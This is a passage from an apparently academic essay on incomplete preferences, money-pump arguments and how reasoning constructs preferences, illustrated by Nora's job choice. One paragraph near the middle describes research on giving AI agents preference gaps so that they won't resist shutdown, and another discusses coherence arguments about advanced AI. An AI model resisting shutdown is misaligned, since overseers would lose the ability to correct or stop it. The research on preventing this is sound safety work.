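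Although no single utility function can represent incomplete preferences, a set of them can. Robert Aumann opened up this approach in 1962, in a paper that, as Duarte (2026), in *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe—Aumann Representation*, recalls, described completeness as "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, among others, developed it further in 2004. The result is a multi-utility representation, in which U is a set of utility functions:

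A ≽ B if and only if u(A) ≥ u(B) for every u in U.

When the options are gambles, u(A) is the expected utility of A. You can think of each function as a way of weighing things up that the agent finds acceptable. She ranks two options only when all the functions rank them the same way.

Nora's choice shows how this works. Suppose she scores the hospice job 3 for pay and 7 for meaning, and the insurance job 7 for pay and 3 for meaning. If she gives pay a weight of *w* and meaning the remaining 1 − *w*, the totals are:

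- Hospice: 3*w* + 7(1 − *w*) = 7 − 4*w*
- Insurer: 7*w* + 3(1 − *w*) = 3 + 4*w*

Suppose also that she considers any weight from 0.4 to 0.6 reasonable and has no view about which is right. The last column adds 0.4 to both hospice scores, perhaps because the hospice offers a small pay rise and more time with patients.

| Weight on pay | Hospice | Insurer | Improved hospice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.4 | 4.6 | 5.8 |
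| 0.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| 0.6 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 5.0 |

The hospice job scores higher for weights below 0.5 and the insurer job for weights above it, so the jobs are incomparable for Nora. She prefers the improved hospice job to the original because it scores higher at every weight. But the improved job's total is 7.4 − 4*w*, which is still lower than the insurer's for any weight above 0.55, so the improvement doesn't settle her choice. If she accepted only a weight of 0.5, she would be indifferent between the original jobs, and any improvement to one would make her prefer it.

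A large enough improvement would still settle Nora's choice. If the hospice raised both scores by 0.8, its job would match the insurer's at a weight of 0.6 and beat it at every lower weight. The wider Nora's range of weights, the bigger the improvement has to be. Incompleteness therefore comes in degrees, and *Comparative Incompleteness* (Karni and Vierø, 2022) proposes ways to measure it.

We could instead count one job as at least as good as another if any acceptable weight supports that ranking, rather than requiring all of them to agree. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (Nakamura and Yanagita, 2025) discusses preferences of this sort, which Lehrer and Teper studied in 2011 for agents with several beliefs about the odds. Such preferences are always complete, but they can violate transitivity. Nora would find the original hospice job at least as good as the insurer's (at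 0.4) and the insurer's at least as good as the improved hospice job (at 0.6). Transitivity would then require her to find the original hospice job at least as good as the improved one, but no weight supports that.

Gaps in preferences can also come from beliefs. In a model by Truman Bewley, the agent has one utility function and a set of probability estimates, and she prefers A to B only if A has higher expected utility under every estimate. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, give the example of someone who can't choose between two insurance policies. She may be unsure how likely she is to fall ill, or how much risk she is willing to bear. Better medical information could help her only in the first case.

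### Gaps that more thought could close

In *Reason and Justice*, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (2016) distinguishes tentative incompleteness, which might go away, from assertive incompleteness, which won't. An agent's preferences are tentatively incomplete if she is still looking for information or working through the considerations when she has to decide. They are assertively incomplete if she has reasoned as far as she can and concluded that neither option is at least as good as the other.

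Sen's example of an assertive gap is a man called Ashraf, who can prevent only one of two terrorist attacks. One would destroy the ancient city of Nineveh without killing anyone, and the other would kill a thousand people somewhere else. Sen thinks that Ashraf could reflect thoroughly and still leave the two unranked, in which case the gap would be the conclusion of his reasoning.

Sen's example of a tentative gap is Buridan's ass, the donkey that starved between two haystacks because it couldn't work out which was better. One stack was very likely bigger or tastier, so a cleverer donkey might have ranked them.

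In both cases Sen recommends choosing an option that is maximal, meaning that no available option is better than it. This is a weaker requirement than being optimal, or at least as good as every alternative. Two unranked options can both be maximal although neither is optimal, so the donkey should eat from either stack. (Whether someone who picks freely between unranked options can be money-pumped is a separate question.)

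Reasoning can construct a preference only if there is a gap that thinking can close and that nothing already settles. The gap must therefore be tentative, since no amount of further thought would close an assertive one. Sen's donkey doesn't meet the second condition, because one haystack was probably better all along and the donkey only had to find out which. Suppose Nora reflects and narrows her range of weights. She prefers the hospice if she ends up between 0.4 and 0.45, and the insurer if she ends up between 0.55 and 0.6. She has constructed a preference if she could have reached either range by careful thought and neither was implicit in what she already valued. If she keeps the whole range however long she thinks, her gap is assertive and she will have to act without a preference.

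We often can't tell in advance which situation someone is in. Nora can't know that a gap in her preferences will remain after all further reflection until she has reflected a good deal, and even then she may have missed a consideration that would have swayed her.

### Four accounts of a hard choice

The discussion so far has assumed that apparent gaps in preferences really are gaps, but many philosophers doubt this. Their dispute is mostly about which option is better rather than which one somebody prefers, though each position has a counterpart for preferences. They usually call two options incommensurable if neither is better and they are not equally good, but Chang (2013) complains in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* that philosophers have applied the word to "a jumble of loosely related ideas".

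**Incommensurability.** Raz thought that neither career in his example is better, that they are not equal, and that we overlook nothing when we fail to rank them. On this view, Nora's range of acceptable weights would fully describe how she values pay and meaning. The main argument for this view is the small improvement test.

The usual objection is that the test relies on how things seem. It needs the premise that the improved legal career is *not* better than the musical one, but we may be entitled to say only that it doesn't seem better to us. Cian Dorr, Jacob Nebel and Jake Zuehl go further. They argue from the logic of comparatives that, whatever quality we compare two things for, one of them must have at least as much of it as the other. This is a serious challenge to the claim that there are gaps in what is *better*, but it matters less for preferences. Nora's preferences are part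 of her psychology, and she may lack a settled attitude to two jobs even if one of them must be at least as good as the other.

Nora's hesitation may come from ignorance of a ranking that does exist. Suppose the correct weight on pay is 0.57. The insurer is then better than both the original hospice and the improved one (5.28 against 5.12 for the improved version). If Nora knows only that the weight lies between 0.4 and 0.6, she can't rank the insurer against either version of the hospice, which is the pattern the small improvement test describes. This account explains her hesitation without a gap in the ranking, and it leaves standard decision theory intact.

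Wang replies that Sartre's student would still find his choice hard even if he could predict exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how his mother would fare without him. This shows that the difficulty isn't just ignorance of the consequences. But the student could still be ignorant of how much each consequence matters, which is the kind of ignorance this account depends on. Wang calls the ignorance view a minority position and doesn't try to refute it.

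A better reply, at least for preferences, is to ask what would make 0.57 rather than 0.56 the right weight for Nora. If some fact about her does, it should show in her behavior, for example as a tendency to return to the same answer when the questions vary and as she gains practice. The experiments on preference reversals and repeated markets found little sign of this when options were closely matched. That isn't conclusive, because a fact can exist and be very hard to measure. Of the four accounts, only the hidden-ranking account rules out construction, because if a ranking already lies behind every hard choice, reasoning can only discover preferences.

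**Vagueness.** Some men are clearly bald, some clearly are not, and for others the question has no determinate answer, even if we count their hairs. The philosopher John Broome argues that "better than" is vague in the same way. If he is right, it is neither true nor false that the hospice job is better, whereas on Raz's account it is false. Broome's view is economical because everyone already accepts that ordinary words are vague. *The small improvement argument* (2008) points out that the test can't distinguish incomparability from this kind of indeterminacy.

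Broome also makes a more ambitious argument that vagueness rules out incommensurability. Imagine a long series of hospice jobs, from dreadful to wonderful, each slightly better than the last. The dreadful ones are worse than the insurance job and the wonderful ones are better. If the jobs in the middle are incommensurable with the insurance job, the zone they form surely has blurred edges. Near the upper edge, it is false that the insurance job is better and indeterminate whether the hospice job is. Under Broome's "collapsing principle", A is better than B if it is false that B is better than A and not false that A is better than B. The hospice job is therefore better, so the edge is not blurred. Incommensurability would thus need sharp boundaries, and Broome concludes that the whole middle zone is vague.

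The argument depends on the collapsing principle, and several philosophers, including Erik Carlson and Johan Gustafsson, have published counterexamples to it. Rabinowicz's *Incommensurability and Vagueness* also disputes Broome's reasoning and gives a formal model in which vagueness and incommensurability coexist. Accepting both seems more natural. It would be strange if 0.6 were an acceptable weight for Nora and 0.601 were not, but the ends of her range can be vague without the range shrinking to a single weight.

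Some people also feel that vagueness is too trivial to explain the student's anguish, because we can settle a borderline case of baldness by decree, but he can't decently toss a coin. I don't think much follows from this. Wang compares his choice with one between Lisbon and Barcelona for a holiday. Even if neither city is better and the two aren't equally good, tossing a coin is appropriate. This suggests that the student's anguish may come from the stakes rather than from the structure of his choice.

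Ruth Chang accepts that sometimes neither of two options is better and they are not equal, but she denies that this makes them incomparable. She proposes a fourth relation, parity, and says that such options are "on a par". Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. To show that the two are comparable, she imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone clearly worse than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with this last sculptor, since he is clearly better. Chang assumes that a small difference in one dimension can't make two comparable items incomparable. If so, Mozart is also comparable with the next sculptor up the line, and so on up to Michelangelo.

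*Parity and Comparability* objects that Chang's assumption about small differences may beg the question. In Nora's case, if the hospice's score for meaning stays at 7 and its score for pay falls to 1.1, the hospice still scores slightly higher than the insurer when the weight on pay is 0.4 (4.64 against 4.6), so the jobs are unranked. If the pay score falls to 1.0, the jobs tie at that weight and the insurer scores higher at all the others, so Nora prefers the insurer. A tenth of a point in one dimension therefore determines whether the pair is ranked. Anyone who thinks that hard choices have this structure already rejects the assumption.

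Rabinowicz has suggested that two options are on a par if it is rationally permissible to prefer either one to the other. This account of parity is less demanding because it needs no fourth kind of preference. It also fits the idea that preferences are constructed, because two people could reason well about the same jobs and form opposite preferences without either making a mistake. Chang thinks an agent can settle such a choice by committing to one option.

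### Letting people decline to choose

Psychologists and economists normally ask people to pick one of two options, which cannot detect incompleteness. If Nora has to name a job and names the hospice, she may prefer it, be indifferent, or have no ranking. Asking her again doesn't help much, because if she switches, an analyst can attribute the change to indifference or a mistake. As Flanigan and Si explain, the statistical models that researchers usually fit to such choices give each option a score and treat any hesitation as noise around the difference between the scores, so a person torn between two strong considerations looks the same as one who doesn't care.

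Forced single choices hide indifference as well. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) let 138 people in a laboratory choose as many items as they liked from each of 50 menus of gift cards. Anyone who chose everything on a menu received a random item from it, so including a less-liked item was risky. People took both items from 16% of the two-item menus. The choices of 100 participants came reasonably close to maximizing some utility function, and 83% of them were indifferent between at least one pair of items. However, the design assumes people have complete preferences, and someone who found two items incomparable might also have chosen both. Another version of the study, *Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab* (2021), also reports a treatment in which people did not have to choose, with 282 participants in all.

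In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues made one group choose between real headsets and let another group pay a small cost to put off the decision until the end of the experiment. About 35% of the people who could defer did so. This group's choices were generally more consistent than those of the forced group, and a model with incomplete preferences explained their behaviour better than standard utility maximization did. These results fit the idea that people defer when they have no ranking. But Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) point out in *Difficult Decisions* that people might also defer because they want to keep their options open or expect to learn more about the headsets.

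The most direct approach is to let people say that they don't know how they rank two options. Nielsen and Rigotti recruited 639 people online to compare simple gambles, such as one that paid $14 if a dictionary's word of the day was not a verb and $2 if it was. Participants could rank either gamble first, rank them exactly the same, or answer "I don't know how I rank" them. To give participants a reason to answer honestly, the experimenters told them that an algorithm would infer their tastes from their answers and then choose a gamble for them from a pair they had not seen. The algorithm ignored every "don't know", so participants could give that answer instead of an arbitrary ranking that might distort its estimate of their tastes.

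Although 39% of participants said at least once that they didn't know, they gave this answer in only about 3% of comparisons. The most undecided person gave it 17 times out of 50. When the experimenters asked people to compare a gamble with itself, 93% ranked the two the same and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. People also tended to report indifference when two gambles had similar payoffs and to say they didn't know when the payoffs were very different. So they seem to have understood the difference between being indifferent and not knowing.

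Ignorance about the world, in this case about how often the word of the day is a verb, does little to explain the "don't know" answers. Nielsen and Rigotti asked people how certain they were of their estimates. Of those who were certain, 36% still answered "don't know" at least once, compared with 43% of those who were not. Among other participants, who were told the exact odds, the figure was 37%. Ignorance of one's own preferences is harder to rule out. When asked why they had answered "don't know", 75% of those who had done so said they "didn't know which gamble" they preferred, but someone who had a ranking and was unaware of it could say the same.

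The same people also compared every pair of gambles without the extra answers, and the order of the two versions was random. In 14% of the cases where they stated a strict preference with the extra answers available, they chose the other gamble without them. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that these reversals indicate gaps that people are unaware of, which would mean that 98% of participants had incomplete preferences. But random mistakes alone could produce a figure almost as high. Someone with a complete ranking who had a 7% chance of slipping on each of 45 comparisons would have a 96% chance of at least one reversal. Stronger evidence is that people reversed most often on the pairs that others said they couldn't rank (the correlations were 0.83 and 0.80), though this could also happen if some pairs were just very close in value.

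Estimates of how many people have incomplete preferences vary a great deal with the method. Nielsen and Rigotti collect several earlier ones:

| Study | What people could do instead of choosing | Share of people who did so |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 1985 and 1987 | Say "I do not know" and let the experimenter choose | About 10% |
| Costa-Gomes and colleagues | Pay to defer the choice | 35% |
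| Nielsen and Rigotti | Say "I don't know" and have the question ignored | 39% |
| Agranov and Ortoleva, 2020 | Randomize over a range of prices or odds | 50–75% |
| Cubitt and colleagues, 2015 | Mark a range of answers as unsure | 87% |

The studies used different goods and questions, so the percentages don't all measure the same thing. Randomizing is especially ambiguous, because a person might toss a coin when she is indifferent or when she likes to spread her risks.

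Halevy and colleagues tried to separate these motives. In each of 12 rounds, 218 participants saw two shapes and bet on which was larger. They could bet on one shape or set the chances of ending up with each bet. They also stated what chance of winning a lottery would make it as good as each bet, giving either a single figure or a range. Someone with a precise estimate of the chances should give two figures that add up to 100%, and should mix the bets only if both figures are 50%. Someone with complete preferences who likes to hedge can consistently give a wider variety of answers, but Halevy and colleagues worked out limits on these too. For example, such a person would not give a range of 45% to 55% for both bets and then mix them equally.

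People mixed the bets in 63% of rounds. Indifference could explain 32% of these cases and hedging another 38%. The remaining 30% fitted neither explanation, and Halevy and colleagues attribute them to incomplete preferences. They regard this share as a minimum, since someone's answers can fit a complete ranking even if they don't have one.

One comparison from their experiment resembles Nora's problem. Participants found it about equally hard to pick the larger of two squares and the larger of two rectangles, and were right 58% of the time with the squares and 55% with the rectangles. With the squares, half gave exactly 50% for both bets, which suggests indifference. With the rectangles, only 18% did so, and 54% gave a range for at least one bet, compared with 32% for the squares. Two squares differ only in the length of their sides, but one rectangle can be taller and the other wider, so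 the considerations can conflict. Still, one of the rectangles was larger, and everyone wanted the money. Participants had trouble ranking the bets because they didn't know which rectangle was larger, whereas Nora knows what both jobs involve but hasn't yet decided how much the difference in pay matters to her.

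## Whether rationality requires a complete ordering

Under standard decision theory, Nora is irrational as long as she has no ranking of the two jobs. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, point out that the theory also provides no guidance for people with incomplete preferences, which are very common in ordinary life. The main argument for the standard view is that someone with gaps in her preferences can make a series of trades that leaves her worse off.

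### Two harmless swaps

Ruth Chang suggested the simplest version in 1997, and Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) examines it in detail. Suppose Nora holds the improved hospice offer, with slightly better pay and more time with patients. She has no preference between it and the insurer's offer, so she accepts when someone proposes a swap. She also has no preference between the insurer's offer and the original hospice offer, so she accepts that swap too. She now holds the original hospice offer, although she prefers the improved one and could have kept it by doing nothing.

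It takes several premises to get from this story to the conclusion that Nora's preferences are irrational:

- If an agent prefers neither of two options, she may choose either.
- Past choices don't matter. What she may choose now depends only on the options still open to her. Gustafsson calls this Decision-Tree Separability.
- She knows from the start which offers are coming. Otherwise her loss might show only that the trader knew more than she did.
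- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something she could have kept for free. "Paying" includes accepting a worse version of what she had.
- If some possible situation would force an agent with certain preferences to act irrationally, those preferences are irrational everywhere. Nora can't defend herself by saying that recruiters never behave like this.

But nothing forces Nora to lose. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A wants to make each trade, whereas Nora could have stopped at the insurer without going against any of her preferences. Gustafsson accepts that this makes the two swaps a poor way to exploit her, since the trader might end up having only exchanged one job for another.

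### Offers she cannot safely refuse

Gustafsson therefore constructs a money pump that does force the loss. He first argues that, of the two swaps, the mistake must have been giving up the improved hospice offer. Swapping the insurer for the original hospice can't have been the mistake, because the improved offer was already gone and she preferred neither remaining option to the other. He also holds that whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent goes on to do, so giving up the improved offer was irrational even if she would have stopped at the insurer.

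This leads to a principle of precaution. An agent shouldn't give up a guaranteed option for a later choice that might leave her with a worse version of it and can't leave her with anything she prefers to it. The principle protects Nora from the two swaps, but a trader can use it against her.

Suppose she holds the improved hospice job, and a recruiter tells her that he will make the following offers in order and leave as soon as she accepts one:

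1. Pay £100 and keep the hospice job.
2. Pay £200 and keep the hospice job.
3. Swap the hospice job for the insurer's, free of charge.
4. Swap the hospice job for the insurer's and pay £100.

If she refuses everything, she keeps the hospice job and pays nothing. The fees are too small to settle her choice between the two employers. Nora works backwards:

- If she reached offer 4, she might accept or refuse, because she has no preference between the jobs.
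- Refusing offer 3 could therefore leave her with the insurer's job and £100 poorer. It couldn't get her anything she prefers to having the insurer's job for free, so precaution tells her to accept.
- Refusing offer 2 would therefore lead to the insurer's job. She has no preference between that and the hospice job less £200, so she might accept or refuse.
- Refusing offer 1 could therefore cost her £200 instead of £100, and couldn't get her anything she prefers to the hospice job less £100. Precaution tells her to pay.

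So Nora pays £100 for a job she already had. One of the ten premises in Gustafsson's full argument is that if a gap between two options remains when one is made slightly worse, it also remains when the other is made slightly worse instead. That seems reasonable for someone torn between two very different jobs. The premise that past choices don't matter is much more controversial.

### Keeping track of what she has turned down

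Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that an agent can protect herself by never choosing an option that she finds worse than one she has already turned down.

If Nora has given up the improved hospice offer for the insurer's, this rule stops her from taking the original hospice offer. It also stops the recruiter from getting money out of her. She won't pay £100 for a swap to the insurer that she refused when it was free, and she won't pay £200 after refusing to pay £100 to keep the hospice job. Because she can foresee this, she can safely refuse to pay at the start, and she ends up with one of the two jobs at no cost.

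Thornley proves that the rule never makes her act against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows what offers are coming, and she can reason backwards. Suppose she turned down A to face a choice between B and C, and the rule forbids B because she prefers A to B. The rule would conflict with her preferences only if she also preferred B to C. By transitivity, she would then prefer A to C as well. Foreseeing that both remaining options would be worse than A, she would have kept A.

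Thornley disputes an argument common in AI safety. Its first premise, which is credited to certain "coherence theorems", is that any agent who doesn't maximize expected utility is liable to pursue a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than an available alternative in some way the agent cares about and better in none. The second premise is that advanced AI systems would avoid such strategies, and the conclusion is that they would maximize expected utility. Thornley examined the theorems usually cited and found that none of them establishes the first premise. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, is that an agent's preferences can be represented as maximizing expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms, including completeness. It doesn't imply that an agent who violates an axiom will lose anything. Another, the complete class theorem, does concern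 dominated strategies, but it assumes completeness and transitivity.

Money-pump arguments are meant to show that rationality requires complete preferences, but they need premises that people can reasonably reject. Thornley adds that Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms all assume completeness, so they fail if completeness isn't required. This is true of the full-strength axioms, but Gustafsson also argues against cyclic preferences, and for a weaker version of the independence axiom, without assuming completeness. Rationality may therefore still constrain preferences in other ways even if it allows them to be incomplete.

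### Whether the rule honours a sunk cost

Gustafsson discusses a policy much like Thornley's, on which an agent who has adopted a plan sticks to it unless she prefers to deviate. He concedes that his argument for completeness would fail if rationality required this, but he doesn't see why it would. Suppose Nora has refused the free swap to the insurer, and the recruiter now asks for £100 to make it. The free swap is no longer available, and she has no preference between the options that remain. Gustafsson regards the lost offer as a sunk cost and sees no reason for it to affect her choice.

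Sunk costs usually lead people astray by making them act against their current preferences, as when someone sits through a bad film because the ticket was expensive. Thornley's rule never does this, because it applies only when Nora's current preferences permit either choice. She then has to choose somehow, and choosing in a way that reliably saves her money seems at least as sensible as tossing a coin.

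However, Gustafsson's argument requires only that breaking the rule wouldn't be irrational, not that the rule is foolish. If breaking it wouldn't be irrational, he argues, Nora should avoid the risk as a precaution. He applies this even to someone who is certain she will follow the rule, which is hard to accept. If Nora had excellent grounds for thinking she would never pay £100 for a swap she had just refused for free, and then paid, it would be odd to blame the earlier refusal.

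The difficulty is smaller still for the AI safety argument, which is about how agents will behave. An agent that reliably follows the rule avoids the loss whether or not rationality requires it to follow the rule. In *Small amendment arguments*, Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) derive the conditions under which the small improvement test and its variants reveal incompleteness, and conclude that these arguments need not show that incompleteness is a problem for rational choice.

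### The case for committing in advance

Thornley's rule compares single options, but an agent can also choose between whole plans. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) proposes a rule for doing so. The agent first finds the plans that are acceptable now, then picks any of them that was not worse than another of them at an earlier point. Petersen proves that this rule protects the agent from sure losses that its preferences merely permit as well as from those they force, including in many cases where the agent is uncertain what will happen.

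The article is partly a reply to the AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell, who had argued that agents with incomplete preferences pursue dominated strategies. In the comments, Wentworth treats such an agent as a committee whose members each have complete preferences and could all gain by making deals with one another. He suggests that a single agent with the same incomplete preferences would therefore commit in advance to act as the deals require, though he says he has never worked through the mathematics.

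An example shows how she might gain. Suppose a coin toss will decide Nora's situation. If it lands heads, she will be working for the insurer when the improved hospice offer arrives. If it lands tails, she will be in the original hospice job when an improved insurer offer arrives, with both of its scores up by 0.4. Either way, she will have no preference between staying and moving. Before the toss, her four plans have these average scores:

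| Plan | Weight on pay 0.4 | Weight on pay 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in both cases | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Move in both cases | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Move only to the hospice | 5.6 | 4.8 |
| Move only to the insurer | 4.8 | 5.6 |

Moving in both cases is better than staying in both cases at every weight Nora accepts. If she tends to stay whenever she has no preference, she would gain by committing beforehand to move. Thornley's rule doesn't help here, because staying never leaves her with a job worse than the one she turned down.

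Petersen replied that an agent who follows the plan-based rule has no such gain left to make. Before the toss, Nora would discard the plan of staying in both cases. But someone with a complete ranking could choose any of the other three plans, depending on the weight she gives to pay. With a fixed weight of 0.5 she would move in both cases, with 0.42 only to the hospice, and with 0.58 only to the insurer. She would not stay in both cases at any fixed weight. So Nora avoids the dominated plan by acting like someone with a complete ranking.

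Wentworth makes a similar complaint about Petersen's proposal in general. As he understands it, the agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if she had complete preferences that fit the plan. Petersen answers with a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't mean it prefers hay, since it might head for the water if offered the same choice again.

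Wentworth's argument is reasonable if we only want to predict what the agent will do after she has chosen a plan. But a person can follow a plan that fits a weight of 0.42 on pay without thinking that this is how much pay matters. Treating her behaviour as proof that she thinks so would repeat the mistake of defining preferences by choices and then finding that those preferences are complete.

Some researchers want AI agents to keep certain gaps in their preferences so that they won't resist being shut down. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes giving agents preferences only between courses of events of the same length. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) study a reward function meant to train agents and language models to choose randomly between different lengths.

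### An ordering by accident

A history of choices can also settle how an agent ranks two options without her having thought about them. Suppose Nora follows Thornley's rule and otherwise accepts any swap between jobs she can't rank. Here are two ways her year might go:

| Job she starts with | Swap she accepts | Swap she then refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Improved hospice | To the insurer | To the original hospice |
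| Improved insurer | To the original hospice | To the original insurer |

If she starts with the improved hospice job, she later refuses to leave the insurer for the original hospice job, because it is worse than the hospice job she gave up. If she starts with the improved insurer job, she later refuses to leave the original hospice job for the original insurer job, for the same reason. An observer who saw only the last decision would think she preferred the insurer in the first case and the hospice in the second. Yet her values, her habits and the rule are the same in both. The only difference is which jobs she was offered first, and she never considered how much pay should count against meaning.

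This process has limits. In the version where Nora starts with the improved hospice job, she will no longer leave the insurer for the original hospice job, but she could still go back to the improved one if it became available again. Petersen proves a general result of this kind for agents who don't foresee later offers. Suppose the options fall into groups, and the agent can compare any two options within a group but none across groups. However many choices she makes, she will always be able to choose freely among at least as many options as there are groups. If no new options appear along the way, her earlier choices don't close any gaps.

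So a person's choices can become more orderly without her values becoming clearer, much as a student's prices for wine and keyboards could be consistent despite starting from an arbitrary number. One way to check whether her values have become clearer is to imagine removing the history behind her choices. If Nora learned that the improved hospice offer had been a clerical error, she would lose her reason for refusing the original one, unless she had concluded that pay mattered more to her than meaning.

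Even a successful money-pump argument would not solve this problem. It would show that Nora should have a complete ranking, but not which one. Setting the weight on pay at 0.5 because it is a round number would protect her from the recruiter just as well as choosing the weight after a year of careful thought.

Completeness may also be compatible with constructing preferences. Gustafsson takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two options in a certain way if one were to compare them, so people can have complete preferences without storing a ranking of every pair. He likens this to a calculator, which can add any two numbers without storing every sum. On this definition, Nora has a gap in her preferences only if she would still fail to rank the jobs after comparing them. The definition works well when the comparison can come out only one way. But if careful thought could lead Nora to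 prefer either job, it is unclear which preference, if either, she had all along.

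## How reasoning can produce a preference

Standard decision theory takes an agent's preferences as given, so it can't describe how thinking might lead Nora to one job or the other. Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, propose that people prefer one thing to another because of the properties they have in mind, and that their preferences change when different properties start to matter to them. Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, present much the same model in terms of reasons.

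### Rankings built from properties

The model has four parts:

- a set of options, such as cakes or jobs
- a set of properties that each option either has or lacks, such as being sweet
- the agent's motivational state, M, which is the set of properties that motivate her at the moment
- a weighing relation, written ≥, which compares combinations of properties

In motivational state M, the agent's preferences follow this rule:

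x ≽ y if and only if {properties in M that x has} ≥ {properties in M that y has}.

In other words, she ignores every property that doesn't currently motivate her and compares what is left.

Dietrich and List give the example of someone choosing between four cakes. One is sweet and healthy, one is only healthy, one is only sweet, and one is neither. Her weighing relation is {sweet, healthy} > {healthy} > {sweet} > { }, where the empty brackets stand for having neither property. This single relation gives her four different rankings:

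| What motivates her | Her ranking of the cakes |
|---|---|
| Sweetness and health | Sweet and healthy, then only healthy, then only sweet, then neither |
| Sweetness | The two sweet cakes tie for first, and the other two tie for last |
| Health | The two healthy cakes tie for first, and the other two tie for last |
| Nothing | All four tie |

When she thinks only about sweetness, the cake that is only sweet counts as {sweet} and the one that is only healthy counts as { }, so she prefers the sweet one. If she then also thinks about health, she compares {sweet} with {healthy}, and her preference reverses even though her weighing relation stays the same.

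Dietrich and List prove that an agent's preferences fit this pattern exactly when they satisfy two axioms:

1. If two options have the same motivating properties, the agent is indifferent between them.
2. If new properties start to motivate the agent, but neither of two options has any of them, her preference between those two options stays the same.

(The proof also assumes that if two motivational states are possible, so is the state that contains only the properties they share.)

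Dietrich and List defend the second axiom against an apparent counterexample. Suppose a man prefers McDonald's to a vegan restaurant that serves no alcohol. He then starts to care whether dinner comes with Bordeaux, which makes him fussier about food, and he comes to prefer the vegan restaurant. Neither place serves wine, so the axiom implies that his preference shouldn't have changed. They reply that a second property, sophisticated food, must have begun to motivate him too.

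That is plausible here, but a defender of the model could always propose another property to explain an awkward result. Schwarz makes a related complaint in *Dietrich and List on reasons*. If you prefer coffee to tea because of the taste, and the coffee happens to come in a red cup and the tea in a blue one, a model in which only the color of the cup motivates you would predict your choice equally well. Schwarz thinks that Dietrich and List have no informative account of what makes a property motivating. He regards their model as a version of multi-attribute utility theory, a standard method of scoring options on several attributes, in which the attributes can vary.

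The model makes testable predictions when combined with assumptions about the agent's psychology. For example, if no more than three properties can motivate a person at once, she can sort her options into at most eight tiers, because there are only 2³ combinations of three properties.

### Whether the ranking was there all along

The woman in the cake shop already had a weighing relation that put health above sweetness, and thinking about health only led her to apply it. She therefore didn't construct a preference in Nozick's sense. Dietrich and List show that we can reinterpret the weighing relation as a deeper and more stable preference over the options as the agent perceives them. If everyone had a complete relation of this kind, reasoning would discover preferences rather than make them.

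Even then, which of the four rankings she ends up with would depend on what she is thinking about as well as on the weighing relation. The preference she has when every property motivates her isn't necessarily her real one. A man fighting an addiction to alcohol, for example, may stay out of a bar because he knows that, once inside, he would feel the appeal of the wine and want to drink. It would be odd to say that his real preference is the one he would have inside, just because more properties would motivate him there. What he knows about wine also stays the same as he goes in and out.

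The weighing relation can have gaps. Dietrich and List mostly assume complete preferences, but they note that if the agent can't compare two combinations of properties, her preferences will reflect this. In Nora's case, we can describe the insurer's job as {well paid} and the hospice's as {meaningful}. Her weighing relation ranks both above { } but not against each other, so she has a preference between the jobs when only one of these properties motivates her and none when both do.

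Nora can't resolve this by consulting her weighing relation, because that is where the gap is. She might have a still deeper preference about how to weigh things, such as a wish not to be someone who puts money first, which she could use. But that preference could easily have gaps too, and we have no reason to assume that there is a complete ranking at some deeper level.

So she has to extend the relation. Dietrich and List say it is an open question whether deliberation can do this or can only change which properties motivate people.

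An agent might need to revise her weighing relation even if she can rank all the options she has met so far. In another of Dietrich and List's examples, each car on the market has exactly two of three properties: it can be fast, big or environmentally friendly. One buyer weighs speed above size, size above environmental friendliness, and environmental friendliness above speed. These judgments are circular, but her preferences among the available cars are complete and transitive in every motivational state because she never has to compare all three properties on their own. If manufacturers introduced three cars, each with a different one of the properties and no others, she could not keep all three judgments and rank the cars transitively. Her earlier preferences among cars need not determine which judgment she should give up.

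### Noticing a consideration

The simplest way for reasoning to change a preference is to bring in something the person had left out. Dietrich and List distinguish this from learning a new fact. They imagine a policymaker who favours invading an oil-producing country because it would make oil cheap. He knows that an invasion means war, but this begins to affect his preference only when he understands what war is like, perhaps after hearing someone describe living through one.

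Nora has always known that hospice patients die. Suppose a nurse now tells her about a month in which nine patients the nurse had grown fond of died, and Nora starts to give weight to the grief. She is then comparing {meaningful, full of grief} with {well paid}. Her weighing relation may rank {well paid} higher, even though it didn't rank {meaningful} against {well paid}. If so, she now prefers the insurer.

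Schwarz points out that we also use the word "reason" for facts that matter only because of something else. Rain is a reason to carry an umbrella only because you want to stay dry. If Nora finds out that the hospice is next to a railway station, she learns how to get something she already wanted, a short commute. The nurse's story is different because it makes Nora care about something that had not affected her preferences before.

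Noticing replaced a comparison that Nora couldn't make with one that she could, but she still couldn't weigh pay against meaning. If the new comparison had been just as hard, she would have been no closer to a preference.

### Making a vague aim specific

Aristotle wrote that we deliberate about what contributes to our ends and not about the ends themselves. If he meant only that we look for effective means, reasoning could never change what Nora ultimately wants. Several philosophers have resisted this conclusion. Aurel Kolnai argued in a 1962 essay that deliberation is mainly about ends, because people usually have several ends that compete. David Wiggins argued in the 1970s that Aristotle's phrase also covers working out what would count as achieving an end. Someone who wants a satisfying profession may know how to enter each profession but not know what a satisfying one would be for him.

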